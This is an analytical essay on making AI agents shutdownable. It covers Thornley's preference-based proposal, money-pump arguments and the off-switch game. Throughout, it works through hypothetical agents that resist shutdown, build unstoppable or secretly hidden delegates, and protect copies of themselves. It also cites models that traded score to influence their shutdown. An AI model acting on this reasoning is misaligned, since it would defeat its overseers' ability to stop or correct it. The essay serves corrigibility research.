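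A parent agent that has little reason to prefer an unstoppable delegate does not therefore have a reason to prefer a stoppable one. If a working stop mechanism takes a tenth of a unit to add and makes no difference to anything the parent cares about, the parent will leave it out.

An agent that cared only about results before its shutdown would also be less useful, because people usually want an agent's work to last after they switch it off. It might build a bridge that stands only until the shutdown, or take out a loan that falls due the day after.

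### A robot that protects its parent

In one of Thornley's own examples, a neutral agent builds a robot to resist shutdown. The agent earns \$1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss determines what comes next. If the agent is unlucky, it runs for a third step but earns nothing. If it is lucky, the third step would bring \$3, but there is an 80% chance people shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the agent is lucky, which cuts the chance of shutdown in that case to 20%.

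A neutral agent ignores the fact that the robot makes a third step more likely. But the robot also raises the average earnings in a three-step life from \$2.50 to \$3.33, because a larger share of these lives are now lucky ones. A two-step life earns \$2 either way. If the robot is free, the neutral agent therefore builds it.

This is a version of "managing the news", the problem that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Thornley replies that building a robot costs money. If this one costs \$1, the agent earns less on average at both lengths and doesn't build it. At prices in between, whether the agent builds it depends on Neutrality+. With equal weights, the agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents.

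Once the coin has landed, a neutral agent would not give up anything to resist shutdown. The danger is that it can commit itself in advance, and building a delegate is a convenient way to do that. The plan works better if the delegate doesn't share the agent's neutrality.

### What a copy inherits

Thornley is optimistic mainly because perfect copies of the parent agent are easy to make and will be as neutral about shutdown as the parent. In the building example, the parent can therefore use a copy of itself, which is nearly as good as the unrestricted delegate.

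A copy also inherits any faults in the parent's neutrality. On the main test, the language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST still usually gave up part of their score to influence their shutdown. A thousand copies of one of those models would presumably do so about as often, and they would all fail in any situation where the training had failed completely.

Even a neutral agent and its perfect copy might keep each other running, because each is neutral only about its own shutdown. Suppose both want as many paperclips in the world as possible, and people can shut them down separately. The copy can give up 1 paperclip to keep people from shutting down the parent, which will then make 8 more. However long the copy itself runs, protecting the parent results in a net gain of 7 paperclips. The parent has the same reason to protect the copy, although neither would give up paperclips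 to keep itself running.

A shared shutdown signal would close this gap. If one signal stops both agents, the copy can't keep the parent running longer without also running longer itself. Blocking the signal then only leaves the copy 1 unit worse off than it would be if it ran equally long without blocking it. But people could no longer stop one faulty copy and leave the others working.

### How hard is it to make a copy less neutral?

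A parent that wants an unrestricted delegate could copy itself and change the copy. Thornley thinks this is hard, because the parent would have to remove the copy's neutrality while keeping its capabilities, and that would probably take a training process.

The experiments with language models suggest that such training need not be large. Cullen and colleagues used only about two thousand prompts, and the reward determined whether a model chose between lengths largely at random or hardly ever did so. The reward had little effect on the quality of the work the model chose. This evidence is indirect because the researchers compared two versions of each model and did not try to turn a neutral one into an ordinary one.

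A parent might be able to make its delegate resist shutdown through instructions alone, without any training. In the shutdown experiments that Thorstad discusses, an instruction to comply nearly eliminated some models' resistance. A different instruction might increase resistance, and a parent often writes its delegate's instructions. However, the models in those experiments weren't trained to be neutral about shutdown, and such training might make a model harder to sway.

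The difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on access. A parent that can't read its own parameters or rent computing power can't retrain a copy of itself. Running one more training job may be easy for a parent that already runs them as part of its work.

### The parent's own alignment problem

If the parent does train a new agent, it has to make sure the new agent will do what the parent wants, a point Thornley takes from Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Salib questions the common assumption that a capable AI with a goal would try to make itself more capable. The improved version might have different values, and it would then want to preserve them. Salib doubts that the original could foresee such a change and stop in time unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a model is doing from its parameters.

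In the building example, suppose there is a 12% chance that the unrestricted delegate has the wrong goal and contributes nothing. Its expected yield falls to about 15.8 − *c* in a short life and 29.9 − *c* in a long one, so the copy is better at both lengths even if *c* is zero. A delegate with the wrong goal could also do active harm, in which case an even smaller chance would be enough to deter the agent from building it.

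However, this depends on the parent being able to copy itself. If it can't, it compares the unrestricted delegate with working alone, for 10 or 20 units. With *c* at zero, working alone would then be better at both lengths only if the chance of failure were above 44%.

The parent also has to recognize the risk. In an interview with Lawfare, Salib said that the danger of runaway self-improvement is somewhat lower if AIs understand its risks before they can improve themselves. An agent that could retrain a model but hadn't thought about value drift would go ahead. An agent that had solved the alignment problem would also have no reason to fear retraining. People can therefore rely on Salib's argument only while the parent understands the alignment problem but can't solve it.

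A cautious parent has a reason to build a delegate that it can stop, in case the training goes wrong. It has no similar reason to let people stop a delegate that is doing exactly what the parent wants. So Salib's argument gives reason to expect delegates that obey their parent, but it doesn't show that people could shut them down.

### Delegates that are not copies

Thornley's replies are about copies and altered copies, but a parent might instead train a smaller model from scratch because it needs less compute to run. The parent would still face Salib's problem, though in a milder form if the delegate has one narrow job and can do little else. But such a model inherits none of the parent's parameters. If the parent trains it on examples of good spreadsheets, it won't learn from them to be neutral about shutdown.

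Using another developer's model is even easier. *AOrchestra* already lets a parent choose the underlying model for each delegate. The parent doesn't have to train anything, and the developer has presumably solved much of the alignment problem already by making the model do what its users ask. The extra cost *c* may be little more than the price of using the model. The model is still an unrestricted delegate in the sense used here, whatever other safeguards it has, unless its developer has also trained it to be neutral.

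If the delegate is a plain optimizing program, the parent writes the goal into its code. This removes the risk that training will produce a different goal, but the parent may still write down the wrong one. The program also won't be neutral about its own shutdown unless the parent writes that in too.

Most such programs are still harmless. A program that schedules deliveries isn't neutral about shutdown, but its model doesn't include the possibility that people might switch it off, so it doesn't resist and is shutdownable despite being unrestricted. The danger begins when a program plans with a model of the world that includes its own continued running and the people who might end it. A parent that wanted a powerful planner might well include both, because they help with planning.

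These options matter because Thornley's case for copies rests largely on the cost of the alternatives, which depends on what else is available. Other agents can also change that cost. In the 2024 post, Thornley said that he hadn't thought much about situations with several agents, and that others might be able to get this kind of agent to do undesirable things for very little. In the building example, the parent copies itself if *c* is 4.5, but if another agent offers to cover 3 units of the cost, *c* falls to 1.5 and the parent builds the unrestricted delegate.

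### Watching for new agents, and training against them

Thornley's last reply is that people can watch for agents that make non-neutral agents and train them not to. He thinks this is much easier than watching for every way of resisting shutdown. That is plausible when the parent starts a large training run, which uses a lot of computing power and leaves records. It is less plausible when the parent calls another company's model or writes a planning program, since coding agents do both in ordinary work. Even after noticing that the parent had made a new agent, overseers would still have to work out whether that agent was neutral.

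Training the parent not to make such agents is also hard. In the 2024 post, Thornley expected that designers would have to train an agent to value, for its own sake, making only corrigible subagents. He listed three ways this could fail. Trainers might reward the wrong behaviour because they can't always recognize a bad subagent. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of bad subagent that came up in training. Or it might already have other goals and pretend to have learned this one.

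He thinks POST makes the second and third failures less likely, and explains why using the example of repairing a broken shutdown button. Suppose a proper repair requires connecting ten wires, but training has given the agent an urge to repair that is fully satisfied after connecting nine. An agent that maximizes money has a strong reason to stop at nine, because a working button might cut short its earning. An agent that satisfies POST has no such reason if both repairs take equal effort. It also has less reason to deceive its trainers, since avoiding the training would save it only the effort of making repairs.

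Thornley extends this to subagents, but only for a parent that doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown. A parent that does care could gain a lot by building an unstoppable delegate (100 extra units in the example above), so it would have much more reason to exploit any gap in what it had learned, or to hide its goals during training.

Watching for delegates works better if the parent doesn't hide them, and Thornley argues that a neutral parent usually won't. In a variation on his robot example, the agent can build the robot secretly, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly, which saves 50 cents but raises that chance to 99%. The neutral agent builds it openly, because secrecy costs more and its only benefit is to make immediate shutdown less likely.

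Ryan Greenblatt challenged this idea in the comments on the 2024 post. He imagined an agent that cares about the number of paperclips in the long run and secretly builds a successor with no shutdown button. Secrecy takes extra effort, but building the successor openly isn't necessarily better at every length. If people know about the successor, they may fight it even if they leave the parent running, and it will then do worse than if they had never known. Secrecy is worth the effort in that case, so Neutrality doesn't rule it out.

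In the building example, let *c* be 1, and suppose secrecy lowers the yield by a further 0.5. An unrestricted delegate yields 17 or 33 if built openly and 16.5 or 32.5 if built secretly, so the parent has no reason to hide it. Now suppose that, at either length, people who know about the delegate have a 5% chance of destroying it before it achieves anything. The open version's expected yields fall to 16.1 and 31.3. The secret version is now better at both lengths, so Neutrality requires the parent to hide the delegate.

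Thornley replied that if an agent openly does what it wants and people don't shut it down, this suggests that those people are willing to cooperate and so are less likely to attack its successor. Greenblatt answered that it is very unclear why people would leave such an agent running, and that the parent's choice depends on the reason. He said his example was a worst case that might not be realistic, but he thought that one failure of the guarantee made others likely.

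He also considered a remedy in which people commit to leaving the agent and its successor alone with some tiny fixed probability. If the agent then survived for long after openly building a successor, it would probably be because people had kept this commitment, so the agent would have no reason to hide the successor. Greenblatt thought the idea had serious problems. He argued that if designers could make an AI care that much about such an unlikely case, they could solve the safety problem in a simpler way.

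Thornley has since argued that secrecy helps only if people who noticed the delegate would attack it without also shutting down the parent, which he thinks is unlikely. This is a good answer for a parent that doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown, because it loses nothing it cares about if people stop both agents. But a parent that does care would lose everything the delegate would have gone on to make, so it has a reason to hide the delegate even if people would always stop both.

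### Counting the delegates' lives as well

The problem comes from counting only how long the parent runs, so designers could try to count how long its delegates run too. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so designers could in principle choose a different event. Carey and Everitt do something similar in their work on human control, where the shutdown variable also covers subagents.

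One version would measure length up to the moment when the last member of the group stops. An agent with POST over these lengths would have no preference between a group that stops on request and one that carries on. Under the old definition, a short-lived parent that counts what happens after its own shutdown compares a copy that stops at 16 with an unrestricted delegate that goes on to 118 − *c*, so it builds the delegate for any *c* below 102. Under the new definition, it compares 16 from the copy with 18 − *c* from the delegate if the group stops early, and 116 with 118 − *c* if the group carries on, so it builds the delegate only if *c* is below 2.

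That is a large improvement, but the unrestricted delegate still gains 2 units by working faster, and copies can still protect each other. If the copy will be running anyway, keeping the parent running too doesn't change when the last member stops, so the copy can still spend resources to do it.

To prevent that, designers could record a separate length for every member and allow preferences only between outcomes in which all of these lengths match. A parent with ten delegates and two possible lengths for each agent would then have 2,048 combinations of lengths, and trainers would have to decide how much weight to give each one. A worse problem arises if a delegate that the parent never builds counts as having a life of length zero. Building it would then mean using resources to change a length, which a neutral agent refuses to do. The parent would be safe, but it would never use resources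 to build a delegate, even one that people wanted.

Either version also gives up some of the simplicity that makes POST attractive. In his replies to Greenblatt, Thornley argued that POST is easy to learn because any capable agent will keep track of how long it remains operational. An agent with the wider condition would have to keep track of everything it had set running, including the delegates of its delegates, and decide which of these count, which is the problem Armstrong raised about defining a subagent. Trainers would have to measure the same thing to reward it. In a closed test environment, they could count the programs still running, but they would miss any delegate the parent had managed to start elsewhere.

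## Would an agent with incomplete preferences hand over to one with complete preferences?

POST leaves an agent with incomplete preferences, which some critics think are unstable. If the agent could do better by its own standards with complete preferences, it would have a reason to acquire them, and it might then lose its neutrality about shutdown. It could change its own parameters or commit to a fixed policy. It could also build a successor with complete preferences and let it take over, which may be the easiest option for an agent that can start other models but can't edit itself.

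### How a gap can cost an agent

The critics start from a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. Suppose the agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason, ending up with A− when it could have kept A.

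For the paperclip agent, A might be a long life with 8 clips, A− a long life with 7, and B a short life with 5. If the agent accepts each trade half the time, it ends up with A− in a quarter of cases.

The loss can be much larger than one clip. Most gaps in human preferences close once one option gets bad enough. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but he would choose pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. The gaps in POST never close, however bad an option gets. Two trades could therefore take the agent from a long life with 8 clips to a long life with none.

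An agent could protect itself by trading only for things it prefers to what it has. It would then keep A. But if it started with A−, it would refuse to trade for B, and so miss the chance to trade B for A afterwards.

### The committee argument

John Wentworth once defended this cautious policy in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He suggested viewing an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. He called the members "subagents", but they are parts of the agent, or just a way of describing it, not delegates that it builds.

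In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) retract the defence. In their example, two members called John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto any trade.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first, so their committee has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

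Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree to give up these two vetoes. In the trade from mushroom to anchovy, John loses 1 and David gains 2. In the trade from anchovy to pepperoni, John gains 2 and David loses 1. If both trades happen, each gains 1 overall. The agreement also gives the committee a complete ranking of the three toppings, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

This works less well if one trade is more likely than the other. Suppose that, out of 100 committees, 10 have mushroom and will be offered anchovy, while 40 have anchovy and will be offered pepperoni. If every David gave up his veto, the Davids would lose anchovy far more often than they gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the agreement random. In this example, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one in four. Ten committees then move from mushroom to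 anchovy and, on average, ten move from anchovy to pepperoni. The expected number with anchovy stays the same, and the net change is from mushroom to pepperoni.

They argue that an agreement like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third option. The agent would keep making such commitments until it acted as if it maximized a single utility function.

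POST creates many gaps of this kind, and Wentworth has since explained what the argument would mean for a shutdown button. An agent can't exchange a finished short life for a longer one, but it can change which situations lead to a long life. Suppose a long life would yield 10 clips in good conditions and 2 in bad ones, the conditions are equally likely, and people shut the agent down early half the time in both. The average long life then yields 6 clips. Now suppose the agent commits in advance to sometimes blocking the button in good conditions and sometimes pressing it in bad ones, so that its chance of a long life is 90% in good conditions and 10% in bad ones. Its overall chance of a long life is still 50%, but the average long life now yields 9.2 clips, so the agent has gained without favouring either length.

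Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post partly in response to an early version of Thornley's proposal. They concluded that incomplete preferences could not make agents shutdownable unless someone found a way around their argument. They also describe the argument as an intuitive sketch. For example, they assume that the members agree about which offers are likely and that the members' preferences are fixed, though the value of holding a particular pizza may change as time runs out.

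### Planning ahead instead

Thornley answers the money pump with *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that foresees both trades can plan to keep A, or to take B and then refuse A−. If it starts with A−, it can take B, planning to trade it for A. The agent can follow any of these plans without deciding whether A is better than B.

Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational. The agent refuses to trade B for A− solely because it once had A, and they think preferences shouldn't depend on the past in this way. Thornley replies that designers only need an agent that makes plans and keeps to them, whether or not that is rational. He also cites several works, including Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), that discuss and challenge the idea that agents would complete their preferences to escape money pumps.

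Planning weakens the committee argument too. John and David ignore later trades when they veto each trade, yet they negotiate their agreement only for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and call the members "inconsistently myopic". Thornley pressed the point in an exchange with them. A committee that can see the whole sequence of trades can go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy without changing its preferences, while one that can't see it has no reason to change them because it doesn't know what it could gain.

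Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might set the preferences of a short-sighted agent. A parent could be such a designer. It has a reason to give complete preferences to a simple delegate that reacts to each offer as it comes, even if the parent doesn't need them itself. But the delegate only needs a complete ranking of the things it trades, and those need not include how long it runs.

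Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports the planning reply with proofs. It proposes a rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, under which the agent compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another available plan. If several plans remain, the agent picks one that is not worse than any plan that was available earlier. In the money pump, an agent that has traded A for B will therefore refuse A−, because A, which was available earlier, is better.

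Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences aren't circular, as they would be if it preferred A to B and B to C but liked C at least as much as A. The result also holds in many cases where chance affects what happens next. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its current preferences, because the rule's extra condition only breaks ties.

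### Can repeated choices close the gaps?

An agent that avoids money pumps may still come to act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences. Once it has given up A for B, it will always refuse A−, as if it preferred B to A−. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. If it happened often enough, the agent could behave like one with complete preferences without ever adopting them.

Petersen thinks this is harmless when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule's choice was still arbitrary.

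For agents that discover new choices as they go along, he proves a limit on trammelling. If the discoveries bring no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If they do, suppose the outcomes fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups. Then the agent can always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. Under POST, each length of life is a group, so an agent with ten possible lengths could always choose freely among at least ten outcomes, one for each length. The proof doesn't cover chance events.

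Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's post, objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start. If the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it preferred that plan, it hardly helps that it could have picked another. It might choose a plan in which people press the shutdown button or one in which they don't, and either way it might then stop them from changing the outcome. He added that he might be thinking about the problem in the wrong way.

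The objection seems right for an agent that has only gaps between lengths and knows how its choices will turn out. But under uncertainty, Thornley's agent also prefers allowing shutdown to costly resistance. In an exchange with Wentworth, Thornley argued that trammelling turns gaps into preferences but can't remove or reverse existing preferences. Trammelling could make the paperclip agent resist only if the agent first faced a choice between a certain short life with 1 clip and a certain long life with 2, and later thought both lengths were possible whichever way it chose. Thornley doesn't expect a competent agent to move from certainty to doubt like this, though he said he was not yet confident in the argument.

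That reply fits deployment better than training, since trainers instil POST by presenting choices between lives that are certain. But the DReST reward favours choosing randomly between lengths, which should work against any lasting preference for one of them.

Petersen's own results less clearly apply to a neutral agent when chance is involved. He represents an agent's incomplete preferences as a set of complete rankings, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it is higher in every ranking. For the paperclip agent, one of these rankings would order options by total expected clips and so place resisting above allowing shutdown, by 1.8 to 1.2. An agent represented this way would have a gap between the two options, while a neutral agent prefers to allow shutdown. Petersen left the implications for Thornley's design to later work.

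### Two ways to complete the preferences

A parent that sticks to its plans doesn't need a successor with complete preferences, because it is already safe from money pumps. But that isn't a reason to avoid such a successor, since an agent can lack a preference between two options without wanting its successor to lack one too. Suppose a successor would always choose a guaranteed long life over a guaranteed short one. The parent would have chosen between them at random, but it has no objection, because it was willing to pick the long life. The resources needed to build the successor count against building it only as they would for any delegate.

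Which complete preferences the successor has matters more for safety. A *length-neutral* successor ignores how likely each length of life is, as a neutral+ agent does. A *length-sensitive* successor, such as a plain paperclip maximizer, will give something up for a longer life if it expects to achieve more that way. Both kinds can have complete preferences over the options they will actually face, but the length-sensitive successor has a much stronger reason to resist shutdown.

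The committee argument can lead to either kind of agent, depending on who the members are. If some members favour long lives and others favour short ones, a deal between them would set how many clips an extra step of life is worth, and the result would be a length-sensitive agent.

In a discussion with Petersen, Wentworth suggested a model closer to Thornley's design, with one member for each time at which shutdown might come. If each member judges options only by how well things go when shutdown comes at its own time, they all vote to allow shutdown in the paperclip case. They may still disagree about whether to invest the user's money, since the short-life member wants \$1 now and the long-life member wants \$3 later. If they settle this by adding up their scores with fixed weights, the result is Neutrality+. The agent could therefore complete its preferences, much as Wentworth and Lorell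 expect, and still ignore how likely shutdown is at each time. It would also still have Neutrality+'s weakness in evidence-of-power cases.

Whether a neutral parent prefers one kind of successor to another depends partly on whose shutdown counts. Suppose one signal stops both parent and successor, so their lives end together. In the paperclip case, a length-neutral successor allows shutdown and makes 1 clip in a short life or 3 in a long one. A length-sensitive successor resists shutdown and makes 0 clips or 2, respectively. The parent prefers the length-neutral successor because it makes one more clip at either length.

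So the parent has a reason not to hand over to a length-sensitive successor, but it is a weak one, because resisting shutdown wastes only one clip. If the successor were also faster and made 2 extra clips at each length, it would make 2 or 4 clips, and Neutrality would require the parent to choose it. The reason can also disappear if the signal stops only the parent, because Neutrality covers only the parent's own shutdown.

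### What remains of the worry?

On Thornley's account, a neutral+ agent can rank all the options it will meet in deployment, so a trader would find no gap in its preferences to exploit. If he is right, the agent would gain nothing by handing over to a successor that differs only in having complete preferences.

But another kind of money pump could still work. Neutral agents violate *Independence*, the principle that an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a gamble offering some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in its place. Thornley's example can be set up as a coin toss. After heads, the paperclip agent has a long life with 1 clip. After tails, it chooses between two options.

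| Choice after tails | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 80% chance, 1 clip | 20% chance, 6 clips |
| Resist | 20% chance, 1 clip | 80% chance, 5 clips |

After tails, the agent allows shutdown, because this yields as many clips as resisting in a short life and one more in a long life. Before the toss, however, it would rather be an agent that resists after tails. At that point, its possible long lives include unlucky ones that follow heads as well as lucky ones that follow tails, and resisting after tails makes the lucky ones a larger share of the long lives. A long life yields about 2.8 clips on average if the agent will resist after tails and about 1.8 if it won't. A short life yields 1 clip either way.

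This is the "managing the news" that led Thornley's agent to build a robot in an earlier example. Before the toss, the parent has a reason to hand the later decision to a successor that will resist shutdown. If it weights the two lengths equally, it would give up as much as 0.47 clips at each length to do so. A copy wouldn't help, because it would allow shutdown after tails, as the parent would. So the parent wants a successor with different preferences, even though its own are already complete.

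Resolute choice makes this worse, because an agent that sticks to its plans could decide before the toss to resist shutdown after tails, and then do so without needing a successor. An agent that always acted on its current preferences would allow shutdown after tails, but if it foresaw this, it would have a reason to build a delegate that wouldn't. Designers would therefore want an agent that sticks to its plan when it has a preferential gap but drops the plan if it comes to prefer something else. This would stop the agent itself from resisting after tails but leave the incentive to delegate.

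Thornley acknowledges that money pumps of this kind might lead neutral agents to modify their preferences, but replies that such changes are likely to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice. If an agent did change itself, he thinks one of its best options would be to become an agent that shuts down immediately unless it gets the very best news.

The coin example supports this last point. Suppose the agent can arrange a 99% chance of early shutdown after heads without losing any clips. The average long life then yields about 5.8 clips if the agent allows shutdown after tails, and about 5.0 if it resists. Resisting mainly wastes a clip because few long lives after heads remain to pull down the average.

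Thornley calls this result "quite benign". It is for safety, but an agent that switched itself off after most disappointments wouldn't get much done. The result also depends on the agent being able to shut itself down easily. If people made this difficult so that the agent would keep working, a successor that resists shutdown after good news would become the more attractive option.

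## Why would uncertainty make a machine leave its off switch alone?

A neutral agent accepts shutdown because it has no preference about how long it runs, while a deferential agent accepts it because the human's decision to shut it down is evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the deferential case as a game between one human and one robot.

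The robot moves first. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human, with shutdown worth 0. The robot tries to get her as much value as it can, but it doesn't know $U$, only a probability for each value $U$ might take. The human knows whether the action would be good for her, though she could not have written down all her preferences in advance.

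### What waiting is worth

If the robot acts at once, it expects $E[U]$, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. Without asking, the best it can do is the larger of these. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so the result is the larger of $U$ and 0 in every case. On average, waiting is at least as good:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

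This holds because the larger of $U$ and 0 is never below either of them, so its average can't be below $E[U]$ or 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or do harm.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 6 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone instead of acting at once. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, acting would yield 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so it would still wait, but would gain only 0.1.

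The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would yield 1 and disabling the switch would yield 2, so the robot would do better to disable it. In the original example, the robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since that would yield 0 and waiting yields 6. Under utility indifference, by contrast, an agent gains nothing from a working switch and so has no reason to protect it.

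The result assumes that the robot is already trying to maximize the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make an agent with any goal accept correction, describes getting a robot to do this as a difficult open problem. A robot that cared only about paperclips would learn nothing useful for its goal from the human's choice in the off-switch game. Thornley's neutral agent is meant to allow shutdown even if it has that goal.

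### How reliable must the human be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

In the numerical example, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\epsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields $6 - 10\epsilon$, which is better than acting if $\epsilon$ is below 0.4, the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be mistaken than it is. The robot that is 99% sure therefore waits only if the human errs less than 1% of the time.

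People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this too. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

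Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that some disobedience is desirable. They study a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to infer what the human wants. They prove that a robot acting on the best such inference serves the human at least as well as one that obeys every order, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, a robot that learned this way obeyed less and less, until it followed only optimal orders.

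These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Since it probably won't, Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, for example by letting the robot consider more things that the human might care about. They found that a robot obeyed too little when its model left out something the human cared about, and obeyed more when its model included irrelevant features.

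In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) is more worried about robots that overrule people. In his example, an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if her answer is always right. Her answer might mislead Rob because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob's designers can't easily make it ignore these possibilities, because it needs a realistic picture of people for its other tasks.

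Rob would still listen to Alice if it could then decide for itself. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, deferring to her yields slightly less than 40, while listening and then deciding yields exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Alice therefore has control only if Rob defers to her, not if it merely learns from her.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to an unreliable answer if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. This problem is more serious than the 1.2% figure, which comes from an example where Rob is already confident and has little to lose by booking. In the earlier example, the human could be wrong up to 40% of the time.

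### What happens once the robot has learned enough?

The gain from waiting fell from 4 units to 0.1 as the robot went from 60% to 99% sure. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and prefers not to wait for a fallible one. Designers can't simply keep the robot uncertain, because it would then be bad at its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

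"The Off-Switch Game" also points out that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide whether to act. MIRI develops this into an objection in an article on *fully updated deference*, meaning the deference that remains after an agent has learned everything it can about its goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has two equally likely theories about what people want. If it acts on one now, it achieves 10 units if the theory is right and nothing if it is wrong, or 5 on average. If people switch it off, they will pursue what they want themselves, less skilfully, and achieve 6, so the robot prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it can stay on and study people until it knows which theory is right before acting, it expects nearly 10. It can work this out long before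 it has learned anything, so it resists shutdown.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot believe that it can't learn more by watching people. But it accepts shutdown only because it expects people to act on the correct theory afterwards, and if they do, it could learn which theory is correct by watching them.

People would mainly need to switch the robot off if it ended up with the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. At first it has some reason to keep people around, because it doesn't know the colour. Once it asks and they tell it red, it no longer has that reason.

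Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, replied in the same post that this AI must have started out giving zero probability to everything people really want, which a sensible design would not do. He also argued that "do nothing, keep observing" is another action in the game, so unless the robot is sure that observing is harmless, it should propose observing and let the human decide. And if the robot's final goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

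Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that a robot stops consulting people once it no longer expects to learn anything useful from them, which can happen while it is still uncertain. It can foresee that point and act in advance to prevent people from switching it off. He expects any rule people can currently state for inferring human values to settle on something far from them. People would be unable to correct an AI with a flawed rule, and only a perfect rule would make correction unnecessary.

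Astral Codex Ten suggests that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would change. In the example with two theories, a robot that allows for other theories can conclude that both of its own are wrong when people reach for the switch. A robot that has ruled out all others can only conclude that people are making a mistake. Russell's replies work for the first robot, but designers would have to make sure they had built that kind.

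### What if the robot's model is wrong?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can make the design fail. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games in which a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with her. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates that the bad outcome is worth +54.

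The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because it expects a payoff of at least 2 either way. This causes a loss of 50 units in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 units. The best result in the game is 2, so the human would be better off without the robot. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by carrying on.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. She gets 1 unit from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can bypass the button, the losses return. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for its designers to verify. The robot should also have some reason to keep the module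 even when its other beliefs are wrong. He thinks this is feasible but leaves the design to others.

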